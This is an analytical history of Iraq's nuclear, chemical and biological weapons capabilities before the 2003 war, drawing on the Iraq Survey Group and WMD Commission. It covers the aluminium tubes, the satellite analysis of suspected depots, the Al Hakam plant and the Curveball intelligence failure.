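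Parts of this account are still hard to explain. In late 2002 Iraq's Tho Al-Fiqar factory was making tubes to looser tolerances, and in January 2003 the army approved them for rockets. Iraq evidently did not need such precise tubes, yet it was still negotiating to buy them through a Syrian company when the war began. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this to bureaucratic momentum, the cost of domestic production and the approach of war.

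Iraq's explanation of the tubes was true, but it had also given the IAEA false evidence to support it. In a letter of 6 March 2003, Iraq claimed that measurements of rockets made with the old tubes met the new specifications, but a captured quality-control document gives looser figures for the tubes from Germany.

These inconsistencies do not point to centrifuges. Even the tighter tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuge parts. A foreign intelligence service reported an enquiry about 84-millimetre tubes, which would not have fitted the rocket launcher, but the group could not establish that Iraq was behind it. Iraq also had 500 tons of aluminium shafts, 120 millimetres thick, imported before the sanctions. If it had wanted aluminium rotors, it could have made wider ones from this stock without ordering anything from abroad.

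### What Iraq had lost and kept

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to rebuild it decayed from then on. The group found no concerted effort to restart the programme. To make weapons material with centrifuges, Iraq would have had to redevelop the manufacturing methods, build thousands of machines and produce tonnes of uranium gas to feed them. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, credited its rapid progress to four people, including himself. Two of them had fled the country years before the war.

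Several other purchases that had worried analysts were unsuitable for centrifuges. The MIC ordered a balancing machine that ran at up to 3,000 revolutions a minute, below the speed at which UN controls applied, and could handle parts much heavier than a rotor. It was also developing machines to wind carbon fibre into cylinders, but the cylinders had a minimum diameter of 500 millimetres, which suited a missile and was more than three times the diameter of the old rotor. Experience with either kind of machine could still have helped a future centrifuge programme.

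Two scientists had kept prohibited materials at or near their homes. In mid-2003 al-Ubaydi handed over centrifuge parts and a complete set of workable blueprints, which he had hidden since 1991 for use after sanctions ended. The other scientist, from the magnetic separation programme, handed over technical reports, foreign patents, a mass spectrometer, high-purity graphite and part of a collector.

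Accounts differ on how far the regime was behind this. Al-Ubaydi said that Husayn Kamil had approved the hiding place in 1991 and that Saddam's son Qusay had confirmed the order in 1992, but that nobody had contacted him about it since. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's scientific adviser, maintained that any scientist who kept such things at home was acting alone. The Iraq Survey Group could not show that the government still knew about al-Ubaydi's cache.

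The blueprints could not have replaced the missing factories and staff, but they would have saved a new programme time, since al-Ubaydi's team had needed two and a half years to understand the foreign design. Inspectors can easily miss a small collection of documents. They never found al-Ubaydi's blueprints, although the IAEA found 2,000 pages at another scientist's home in early 2003 (UN News, *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*).

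Saddam also tried to keep his nuclear scientists. From about 1992 the regime moved many of them to MIC companies, sometimes in whole groups. It raised their pay in the late 1990s, and in 1999 Saddam reportedly forbade scientists at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission from leaving their posts. According to Huwaysh, Saddam called the former nuclear staff "my people" and later ordered the commission to keep its nuclear scientists together for new projects. Huwaysh suspected that Saddam had lost patience with the sanctions and wanted to restart the programme, but had no concrete evidence. Around March 2001 the commission's chairman asked Saddam to bring its former scientists back, and Saddam refused because the MIC needed them for other work. His refusal is some evidence that he was not urgently rebuilding a bomb programme.

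The laser and rail gun projects are more ambiguous, because former weapons scientists worked on relevant technology in both. Members of the old laser enrichment team helped develop a copper vapour laser, a type that might be used to separate uranium isotopes. The lead scientist demonstrated a 10-watt model to Huwaysh in July 2002. He said Huwaysh had expressly forbidden enrichment work, and the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of any. The laser went into storage that year and disappeared in the looting after the invasion.

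Khalid Ibrahim Sa'id, who had led the design of Iraq's bomb before 1991, started the Atomic Energy Commission's rail gun project in 1999. A rail gun uses electric current to accelerate a projectile, and scientists can use the impacts to study how materials behave under sudden pressure, which matters in designing a bomb. Sa'id recruited former colleagues, obtained a flash X-ray machine through private contacts and wrote of speeds up to 10,000 metres per second, far above the 2,000 beyond which UN controls applied.

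Most of the scientists who worked on the gun said it was for shooting down aircraft. Saddam badly wanted to hit an American or British plane patrolling the no-fly zones, and captured papers record visits by the air defence commander. Al-Sa'adi thought the idea ridiculous and suspected someone had invented it to get funding. At best, the gun fired a 28-gram piece of plastic at 885 metres per second. The project did train younger scientists in skills that a weapons programme could use, and Sa'id must have known this.

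Late in 2002 Sa'id apparently applied for another government job and listed his work on the rail gun as experience. The Iraq Survey Group doubted that he would have needed a new job if he had been part of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. He reportedly died on 8 April 2003 while driving through a coalition roadblock, before the group could question him.

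## Chemical plants, precursors and the suspected depots

A chemical weapons programme needs reaction vessels, pumps and storage tanks that a pesticide factory also uses, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs equipment that few civilian industries use, such as thousands of centrifuges. The German company Karl Kolb, which helped build Iraq's Al Muthanna weapons complex in the 1980s, described its plants there as "general multi-purpose pilot plants". Pesticide and drug research took place alongside the weapons work, often with the same staff. When Iraq paused chemical agent production after the war with Iran, the complex made shampoo, disinfectant and simple pesticides, according to the Iraq Survey Group.

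An investigator therefore learns little from finding a reaction vessel in a factory. The group looked for evidence of raw materials, equipment, expertise and the regime's intent together. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production after destroying its stockpile in 1991, and no plant set up to make chemical agents or their key precursors.

### Why precursors mattered more than plants

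Iraq could have made mustard agent from basic chemicals it already had. Nerve agents require specialised phosphorus compounds, and the group found no Iraqi plant that could make them on an industrial scale. In the late 1980s Iraq had built three plants near Fallujah to end its dependence on foreign precursors. By 1994 bombing and UN inspectors had destroyed its production capability at Al Muthanna and its supply of precursors. The Fallujah site resumed production in 2000, but it made chlorine and phenol, which have many civilian uses.

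The group investigated four sites for phosphorus work relevant to nerve agents. It ruled out a fertiliser plant at al-Qaim because of the plant's design. A company suspected of making pesticides was instead importing concentrates and diluting them. A planned white phosphorus plant had no equipment. At a munitions factory, investigators found more than 3,000 gallons of white phosphorus, which they thought was for illumination rounds. It could have supported precursor work only on a laboratory scale. The group judged that Iraq could not have produced nerve agents without imports.

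Foreign purchases were therefore the best place to look for a revived nerve agent programme. According to the WMD Commission, the NIE had drawn particular attention to Iraqi attempts to buy nerve agent precursors. The Iraq Survey Group found documents showing that the smuggling network had obtained dual-use laboratory equipment and some chemicals. It found no evidence that Iraq had used the network to buy precursors in bulk, and no credible indication that Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of the phosphorus compounds.

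This is fairly strong evidence, because the same network left contracts, bank transfers and letters about rocket engines, and a bulk chemical order would probably have left similar papers. It is weaker evidence that the embargo stopped a purchase, because Iraq was not refused anything if it never placed an order. The group attributed the lack of production to Saddam's wish to end the sanctions or make them ineffective, and to his fear of attack if anyone discovered new weapons.

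### The chemical industry in 2003

Iraq's chemical industry began to recover in the mid-1990s, and Oil-for-Food and illicit revenue later paid for new plants and repairs. Iraq's capacity to make nitric acid, which its munitions factories needed, tripled between 1998 and 2003. The Indian company NEC helped Iraq build a modern plant for a missile propellant ingredient. But many older plants ran at less than half capacity, and the industry as a whole had not regained its pre-1991 technical sophistication or output.

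The NIE judged that Iraq was expanding chlorine production beyond its civilian needs, since UN-approved imports already met them. Investigators instead found a national chlorine shortage and plants with corroded condensers. The NIE also cited former weapons staff among the managers of chemical plants, but Iraq had few private chemical companies, so most of these people had nowhere else to work.

A research programme for making chemicals in Iraq was harder to interpret. A committee of ministers and officials drew up a list of about 1,000 chemicals, supposedly to help the country make its own drugs and pesticides, and paid universities and state companies to study them on a budget of about $500 per project. By late 2002 engineers had designed a plant with ten production lines that could make a year's supply of each of 100 chemicals. Construction was due to begin in March 2003.

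Three chemicals on the longer list had featured in Iraq's earlier work on the nerve agent VX. Imad al-Ani, who had led that work, told investigators that plans to make two of them showed unequivocally that the regime meant to revive the work. Bilal, the former deputy head of the chemical programme, said that one of the two could be used to make drugs. The Iraq Survey Group called the interest in the three chemicals suspicious but found nothing that linked the research to a weapons programme. It also pointed out that the chemicals would have solved only a small part of the problem of making VX. Iraq would still have needed the phosphorus compounds. None of the programme's projects had reached commercial production by the time of the invasion.

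### How quickly Iraq could have made agent

Estimates of Iraq's latent capability ranged from a few days to two years, largely because they answered different questions.

| Source | What Iraq would have produced | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Survey Group, key findings | Large quantities of mustard | Three to six months | Iraq uses the chemicals, plants and experts it had in 2003 |
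| Iraq Survey Group, body of the chapter | First mustard | Days, or otherwise weeks | Days only if the chemicals are already at a suitable plant |
| An Iraqi chemical weapons expert | First mustard | A few days | Iraq is willing to ruin the equipment |
| Four officials, according to Huwaysh | A mustard production line | Within six months | None stated |
| A former Iraqi nerve agent expert | Significant quantities of nerve agent | Within two years | Iraq imports the phosphorus precursors |

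The shortest estimates are for starting production, while the group's estimate of three to six months is for making large quantities. The nerve agent estimate came from one expert and depended on imports that Iraq had apparently not sought. Iraq would also have had to fill weapons with the agent. Much of its equipment for doing so was gone, but its methods had been crude, and the group judged that it could have recreated them quickly.

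According to Huwaysh, the head of the MIC, Saddam asked him in 1999 how long it would take to build a production line for chemical agents. Huwaysh passed on the officials' estimate that mustard would take up to six months and that sarin and VX would take longer. Saddam never followed up. If Huwaysh told the truth, Saddam was interested in the option, but this is not evidence that he ordered a production line.

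Prewar American estimates of how soon Iraq could start production were similar. In 1995 the CIA thought Iraq could begin making chemical agents within weeks, and in mid-2002 a CIA analyst told senior officials that it could do so within days. Both estimates assumed that Iraq was hiding precursors. Without those precursors, the estimates were still plausible for mustard but much too short for nerve agents.

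Bilal thought a secret weapons programme was unlikely because 400 to 500 people would have had to know about it. The group interviewed nearly 30 of the roughly 60 most important former chemical weapons scientists. None admitted to doing weapons work after 1991 or to knowing of anyone else who had. They had reason to deny it, so their statements are weaker evidence than the lack of precursor purchases.

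### A register of equipment

UN inspectors had tagged dual-use chemical equipment throughout Iraq to monitor its location and use. To meet their demands, Iraq developed a national system for tracking the equipment. The Iraq Survey Group noted that this had unintentionally shown the government where all the important equipment was, so it could have moved the equipment quickly to a weapons project. Iraq had improvised in this way before, and Huwaysh said the country would have accepted using equipment that lasted for only a few production runs.

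Inspectors could check their records to see whether a tagged vessel had disappeared, but only while they were visiting the factories. Between 1998 and 2002, no inspectors were in Iraq to check the register. The group said diversion was possible but gave no example of it.

The UN's knowledge also had gaps. At a drug factory in Samarra, investigators found a hall of stainless steel vessels of up to three cubic metres that Iraq should have declared but had not. The vessels were for extracting substances from plants. Iraq's declarations were therefore incomplete, but the vessels are not evidence of weapons production.

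### From trucks to a stockpile

Through 2001 the American agencies reported no evidence that Iraq had restarted large-scale production. They thought it might have between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agent. The NIE raised that estimate to between 100 and 500 tonnes.

Analysts had turned uncertainty about old materials into an estimate of existing weapons. They took the lower figure from a 1999 estimate based on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what it could make with missing precursors. For the upper figure, they considered the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War and how much agent Iraq could deliver.

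The NIE's claim that Iraq had resumed production came mainly from satellite images. The WMD Commission reconstructed the reasoning:

1. Images showed "Samarra-type" tanker trucks at ammunition depots.
2. Iraq had regularly used such trucks with chemical weapons in the late 1980s and the Gulf War, so analysts took them as a sign of chemical weapons.
3. There were many shipments, so Iraq must already have distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
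4. To do that, it must have restarted production within the past year.

Each step depended on the one before it. If an analyst gave each of the last three steps a 70 per cent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all three were right would be about 34 per cent. The commission complained that analysts had not carried the uncertainty from each step into the next. The agencies said they had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical weapons. They could have considered whether the trucks carried water or were there in case of fire.

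Analysts also pointed to unusual security and freshly graded soil at some depots. After the war, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets American satellite images, concluded that the grading could be routine. It could not confirm the analysts' belief that the guards belonged to the Special Republican Guard.

The reports from human sources were poor. One source said that a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin, and decided that the source must have meant the factory could make both. A defector said that Iraq had made tons of VX in mobile laboratories and had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts rejected the claims they found absurd, kept others and rated his reporting "moderately credible". The CIA later judged him a fabricator. The agencies had also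 cited more than two dozen intercepted communications, but only a handful contained anything usable.

A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons came from their confidence about biological weapons.

### More trucks or more photographs

Analysts believed that activity at the depots had increased from March 2002. That month, the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, but not all the analysts knew about the change. Over 2001 and 2002, image collection aimed at Iraq's banned weapons programmes more than doubled.

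If a tanker truck is at a depot one day in ten, a satellite will record it about once in ten days of photographs and about five times in fifty, even though the truck's movements have not changed. To detect a real increase in truck activity, analysts needed to compare the share of images that showed trucks, or look only at sites that satellites had already covered regularly.

The WMD Commission's formal finding was that the apparent increase in truck activity "may have been the result of increased imagery collection". In its explanation, the commission said that the failure to distinguish more activity from more imagery had "likely contributed" to the mistake. It also wrote, while admitting to some oversimplification, that the Iraqis were not using the trucks more often. That claim is stronger than the formal finding and less well supported, because the commission published no count of trucks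 per image that would establish it.

The problem was most serious at Al Musayyib, south of Baghdad, where analysts thought they saw some of the strongest signs of chemical weapons. Satellites had not regularly photographed the site before March 2002 because nobody had associated it with chemical or biological weapons. Some earlier images must have existed, since the Iraq Survey Group listed sightings of a Samarra-type truck there from late 2001, but they were too few to show analysts what was normal at the site.

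More frequent photography could explain the growing number of sightings, but not the original error of treating a tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons. Even a real increase would have had an innocent explanation, since Iraq was moving conventional ammunition to prepare for an invasion.

### Musayyib and the other depots

The Iraq Survey Group reviewed 11 locations where analysts had reported suspicious movements, counting the barracks and the ammunition depot at Musayyib separately. It visited Musayyib several times, interviewed people who had worked there, studied documents and concluded that there had been no chemical weapons activity. NGA then re-examined its images, using the group's inspections and interviews with former commanders, and decided that the images showed ordinary maintenance and supply work.

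The group published little evidence for this. It referred readers to an annex for a detailed account of Musayyib, but the annex describes seven depots where coalition forces collected captured ammunition and does not discuss Musayyib. The published material gives the group's and NGA's conclusions without explaining what each truck was doing there.

Investigators also searched the depots at Taji and An Najaf and found no chemical weapons. They recovered two of the suspicious trucks from around the Miqdadiyah depot, and neither showed signs of having been used for decontamination. The chapter does not mention the group searching the other six locations, most of which had been destroyed or emptied by looters, bombing or coalition clearance teams. The group wrote in its key findings that it had found "alternate, plausible explanations" for the activity seen before the war, but for these six it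 relied on documents, interviews and images.

A separate search covered ammunition sites near Baghdad. Before the war, American intelligence had received reports that Iraqi forces would use chemical weapons if the coalition crossed a "red line" around the city. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad* that the red line was the last of several conventional defensive positions, an idea Iraqi officers had learned from British military training. Many Iraqi generals believed there was a secret plan to use chemical weapons, though none knew any details. If an American agency had recruited one of them as a source, he could have sincerely reported a plan that did not exist.

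The group gave inconsistent accounts of this search. In the main chapter, it said it had started with 26 sites and visited eight. In an annex, it said it had visited each of 24 sites once, including the Habbaniyah depot, which according to the chapter it did not search. The group concluded the annex with "high confidence" that Iraq had no chemical weapons in its inventory, but in the chapter it acknowledged that a few large caches of munitions might remain undiscovered.

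The Iraq Survey Group's experts had fully examined less than a quarter of one per cent of more than 10,000 weapons caches. Some caches were much larger than others, and the group estimated that it had visited at most about a tenth of Iraq's munitions by weight. A search this limited could easily have missed a single hidden bunker, even though the group had chosen the most suspicious sites.

The search would have been less likely to miss the arsenal that the NIE described. If Iraq had distributed hundreds of tonnes of new agent to its forces, coalition troops should have found chemical shells in many places as they cleared the country. From May 2004 the Iraq Survey Group recovered 53 chemical munitions, including a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a bomb, but all of them appeared to date from before the 1991 war. The group expected more old munitions to turn up, and they later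 did. These finds show that coalition forces could find chemical weapons in Iraq, which makes their failure to find new ones stronger evidence that the arsenal did not exist.

A last-minute request for weapons also suggests that Iraq had none. According to a pre-invasion report, Saddam's son Uday sought chemical agent in March 2003 through an intelligence officer, who sent a messenger to al-Ani. Al-Ani asked for two weeks to study the request, then replied that Iraq had neither suitable facilities nor the precursors. The intelligence officer later denied that Uday had contacted him, so the story is uncertain.

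### The intelligence service's laboratories

From 1991 to 2003, the Iraqi Intelligence Service's M16 directorate hid chemical work from the UN in a series of undeclared laboratories in and around Baghdad. The section that made and tested poisons used five sites in turn, perhaps to avoid inspectors, and had fewer than a dozen staff in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group reported that the programme included tests on people.

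The Iraq Survey Group judged that the laboratories developed substances to kill or incapacitate individuals and were not part of a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. The group also rejected the idea that M16 was preserving the expertise for large-scale production, because scientists who worked with laboratory glassware were poorly prepared to run an industrial plant. Investigators found no precursors for chemical weapons at M16's headquarters or its storage site, but Iraqis had cleared out or looted many of the buildings, which limited what a search could show.

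A former intelligence officer said that M16 had planned to make mustard agents and sarin, and to send some to Europe and the United States in perfume sprayers and medicine bottles. He said M16 could not carry out the plan because it lacked the chemicals. The group could not corroborate this. In its key findings, the group wrote that it had "no indications" that Iraq planned to use the laboratories for chemical weapons research or small-scale production. In the annex on the laboratories, it reported indications that the regime wanted M16 to keep a small production capability, too small to matter on a battlefield. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second relied heavily on a single former officer.

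There is better evidence that M16 had some banned materials. Its director, Nu'man al-Tikriti, admitted that he had ordered his staff to destroy several precursors for mustard and nerve agents in 1996 or 1997. He said these were on a list of prohibited chemicals he had received from the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors. A senior intelligence official claimed that M16 had also made small amounts of two nerve agents, sarin and tabun, in 1997 and then destroyed them. A captured document confirmed that a committee had destroyed chemicals that year, including four containers of phosgene, a poison gas with industrial uses. Investigators could not verify that the committee had destroyed any nerve agent.

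## Biological equipment and the reported mobile laboratories

The Iraqi Intelligence Service also had biological laboratories that UN inspectors never knew about. According to the Iraq Survey Group, an employee said that one had operated for several years inside the Baghdad Central Public Health Laboratory. Staff moved its secret papers to the director's house before an UNSCOM inspection in 1998, and the rooms were emptied in December 2002, the month after inspectors returned to Iraq.

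*Biological Warfare*, the Iraq Survey Group's volume on the subject, argues that a few able scientists with skilled technicians and simple equipment can lay the foundations of a biological weapons programme. Its history of Iraq's programme therefore focuses mainly on people and only secondarily on production plants. Inspectors can destroy a fermentor, the vessel in which microbes grow, but the people who ran it still know how to run another. Makers of vaccines, animal feed and pesticides use similar vessels. Rihab Taha said that the bacteria she kept for growing new agent fitted into one small box.

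American intelligence agencies had already misjudged Iraq's biological programme. Before the Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later declared 30,165 litres, according to the WMD Commission.

The international treaty that bans biological weapons has no verification protocol. Experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 to evaluate 21 ways of monitoring compliance, according to *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, the notes to a book on the subject. They concluded that a combination of measures would work best. In those years, inspectors in Iraq were visiting a biological weapons plant that its owners called a pesticide factory.

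### Al Hakam

In 1988 Iraq began building Al Hakam, which became its main plant for making biological agent, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. After the war Iraq declared the site to the UN but gave it a false history. The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* recounts that officials told inspectors everything there had a "strictly peacetime application". The plant supposedly made a protein supplement for chicken feed and a bacterium that kills crop pests.

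Taha briefed Saddam on the pesticide plan in April 1991. Mahmud Bilal, the chemical weapons official who later destroyed the hidden munitions, told the Iraq Survey Group that the plan was a "100% cover story" meant to preserve the plant for a future programme. Workers scrubbed the site, and Taha made her scientists sign a paper that threatened them with execution if they told inspectors about making agent.

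UNSCOM first visited the plant in September 1991. Iraq's cover story, that the plant made feed and pesticide, was weak because it could make only kilograms of feed protein, while Iraq put its own need at 70 tonnes a year. To make the story more believable, Iraq enlarged the plant between 1992 and 1994. It installed bigger fermentors, extended the water and electricity supply, and put up buildings for even bigger fermentors. These additions also increased the amount of biological agent Iraq could one day make there.

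Al Hakam produced about 40 tons of real pesticide a year. Farmers had to apply it by hand, one plant at a time, and a former agriculture minister confirmed that they disliked it, although Taha insisted it had been well received. An inspector who tested the product would have found that it matched its label, but the programme's former chief anthrax technician estimated that the staff could have switched the line to anthrax in a week if they had the right bacteria.

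Import controls had little effect on the expansion, because Iraq built the new fermentors itself. They mattered more in 1995, when Iraq tried to buy two complete fermentor plants, much larger than anything it had, from a Russian company. Iraqi scientists travelled to Russia and negotiated a deal that included technical help. The deal fell through because the company did not receive an export licence. This is one of the clearer cases of a licensing requirement keeping important equipment out of Iraq, though it depended on the Russian government, not on inspectors or the 661 Committee.

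Inspectors exposed Al Hakam by counting what had gone into the programme. In the autumn of 1994, UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's biological equipment and its imported growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. According to the Iraq Inquiry, this work strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. Early in 1995, the inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that in 1988 it had imported far more growth media than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. On 1 July, several weeks before Husayn Kamil defected, Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk.

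This discrepancy was better evidence than the missing bombs at Al Aziziyah, because a clerical error could not explain why a country with little use for growth media bought large quantities of it. The imports also left traces outside Iraq that officials in Baghdad could not alter.

Iraqis demolished the Al Hakam plant under UN supervision in 1996, nearly five years after the first inspection. For most of that time, the plant was expanding while the embargo was in force and inspectors were in the country. The inspectors had suspected the plant but could not prove what it was for.

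It is less clear how much weapons work Iraq did there in those years. In one passage of *Biological Warfare*, the Iraq Survey Group wrote that the regime had sought to continue developing biological weapons under civilian cover. In another, it reported no indications that Iraq had researched biological agents for weapons after 1991. These statements are consistent only if the "development" consisted of keeping the plant, the staff and their skills ready for later. Iraq did somewhat more than this if an unconfirmed report is correct that researchers at Al Hakam used harmless organisms as stand-ins for anthrax.

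### Giving the programme up

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Baghdad abandoned its biological weapons programme in late 1995. Iraq's economy was at its lowest point. The programme offered no real military capability at the time, but it could cause embarrassment that would delay the end of sanctions. Tariq Aziz said he had persuaded Saddam to make a full disclosure.

The threat of continued sanctions gave Saddam a reason to stop the biological programme, but by then inspectors had also uncovered it, which made it worth much less to him than a hidden one. The evidence is not enough to separate the two causes, because Iraq's economy reached its low point within months of the exposure of Al Hakam.

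In January 1991 Saddam personally authorised the use of biological weapons against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces. From the mid-1990s, the group found what appeared to be a "complete absence of discussion or even interest" in them at the presidential level, and it found no later plans for a new programme. Duelfer argued that missing documents prove little about a leader who rarely gave explicit orders, and that caution should apply here too. But officials remembered remarks that showed Saddam's interest in nuclear and chemical weapons, and if he had cared as much about biological weapons, one of them would probably have remembered that as well.

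The intelligence service's laboratories complicate these findings. Up to five operated in and around Baghdad at various times, and the group had evidence that scientists there had tested poisons, including ricin and aflatoxin, on prisoners until about 1994. It thought the purpose was probably assassination and found no link to military weapons, but it could not establish the full scope of the work because the service or looters had emptied the buildings. Taha suggested that any Iraqi biological weapons programme before the 2003 war would probably have been hidden within the intelligence services. The group noted that this would have required scientists unknown to the UN.

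### How soon Iraq could have started again

The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq could have used existing people and civilian equipment to re-establish an "elementary" biological programme within a few weeks to a few months of deciding to, depending on its scale. It found no sign that the regime was trying. The group thought an effective production capability would have been very difficult to rebuild because spare parts were scarce, public utilities were crumbling and any large project that needed foreign equipment would have attracted attention.

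While UNSCOM was still at work, Sines warned in *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*, a policy forum report, that Iraq could resume making bulk agent immediately if it expected even a few days without inspectors. That warning assumed that Iraq already had the munitions to deliver the agent. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, so it would also have needed munitions.

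The group's visits to civilian sites support its view that Iraq had the equipment. At an agricultural research centre in the Tuwaitha nuclear complex, it found fermentors that UNSCOM had tagged and others that Iraq should have declared but had not. It dropped its earlier suspicion that scientists there had tried to make a bacterium used as a pesticide harmful to people. At Al Kindi, a veterinary vaccine company, every known piece of tagged equipment was still in place. Four tagged pieces were missing from the Al Razi research centre, which looters had stripped.

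Because a plant could restart within weeks, inspectors who visited every few months could miss the whole change from pesticide to weapons agent. UNSCOM had therefore tried to watch some equipment continuously. At a vaccine plant that had made botulinum toxin before the Gulf War, it filled the air ducts with concrete and foam in 1996 and kept cameras running, and a local security firm collected the tapes every two weeks. Cameras could show whether anyone moved a known fermentor, but they could not detect a laboratory that the UN had never heard of. This made the American agencies receptive to claims about mobile plants.

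### Curveball's story

The idea of a mobile plant had some basis in fact. In 1987 Amir al-Sa'adi, the senior MIC official, suggested a transportable system for making biological agent. Taha turned it down in favour of a fixed site, which became Al Hakam. UNSCOM later found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation".

In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad began to describe mobile plants for making biological agents to a foreign intelligence service, which the WMD Commission did not name. American intelligence codenamed him Curveball. He said Iraq had started the project in 1995 to evade inspectors and had hidden the plants behind a programme for cleaning and treating crop seed. He described seven production units at six locations and said three had begun making agent. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12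 workers.

The foreign service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so, saying he refused to speak to them. It passed what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency that handles human sources. Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to establish whether he was truthful, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought that judging his information was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his plants were technically feasible and whether the buildings he described existed, but not whether he had ever worked in them.

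The agencies' language became firmer as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but said they could not confirm this. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. The NIE of October 2002 stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said only that it could have them.

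### How one source became several

The NIE attributed its claim about mobile plants to multiple sources. The WMD Commission's account of them shows how little the others added.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA judged them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody recalled it |
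| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group | One, in early 2002 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
| A fourth source | One | The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate it |

The report from the Iraqi National Congress source was used again in July 2002, two months after Defense HUMINT warned that he was a liar. The warning had gone out as a separate notice and was not attached to the original report, so an analyst who opened the report had to remember it.

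Readers of the NIE could not have seen that its evidence for the mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one man, Curveball. The NIE also described him as "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought the phrase meant he was trustworthy.

### The warnings

In May 2000 a Defense Department employee working with the CIA met Curveball for a medical evaluation meant to show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive. Curveball had a bad hangover. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason Americans could not meet him. By early 2001 the service was complaining that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.

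Besides these reasons to doubt his reliability, there was evidence in 2001 against the story itself. Two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of one of his sites showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites.

In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that parts of Curveball's behaviour were "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators". The service was still inclined to believe much of what he said because his technical descriptions were so detailed, and it officially continued to support his reporting. Both sides of the CIA's later argument could therefore cite the message.

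That autumn, the head of the CIA division that dealt with Curveball's handlers asked their representative over lunch for direct access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the remarks on but did not think them very important, because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

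The disagreement was sharpest on 19 December 2002, at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy. A senior officer from the division argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that his reports had improved suspiciously over time, then declined once he had permission to stay in his new country. A CIA weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The officer objected that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. McLaughlin's assistant, who regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, played down the division's doubts in his written summary.

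The officer had the better argument. An engineer who had worked on the seed project could describe its buildings accurately whether or not he was honest, so the agencies could not use such details to judge his honesty. They needed to check something that only a participant in the weapons work would know, or test a claim that would be false if he were lying. Checking where he was in 1998 would have been a good start.

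### Powell's speech

Before Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful intelligence from his speech. On 27 January the CIA's station in the country that held Curveball warned that his handlers had been unable to verify his reports, and urged "the most serious consideration" before using them. The handlers had agreed to let the Americans use the information publicly but would not vouch for it.

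Accounts of what happened next conflict. The division chief said he struck Curveball's material out of a draft and told McLaughlin that the source might be a fabricator. By his account, McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also said he had mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember such a conversation, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief. Two colleagues recalled the division chief telling them around that time that he had raised the matter with McLaughlin.

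The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard how serious they were. It found that the criticism became milder as officials wrote it down and passed it upwards, and it found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

Powell told the Council that Iraq had built trailers and railcars for making biological agent. According to USINFO's summary of the speech (2003), he said the units reportedly operated from Thursday night through Friday, when, out of respect for the Muslim holy day, the UN did not inspect. He also described the 1998 accident. The speech also drew on the Iraqi National Congress source. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two meetings to check the text, but he did not realise that the information came from this source.

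### The trailers found in 2003

In April and May 2003, coalition forces recovered two trailers carrying tanks and pipes, one near Irbil and the other near Mosul. The Pentagon announced the first find in early May. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official, said American and British experts had concluded that the trailer appeared to have no use except making biological agents. Tests on the surface of the equipment had found no trace of such agents. Cambone explained that someone had washed the vehicle with a "very caustic substance", according to the DVIDS military news release *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility*.

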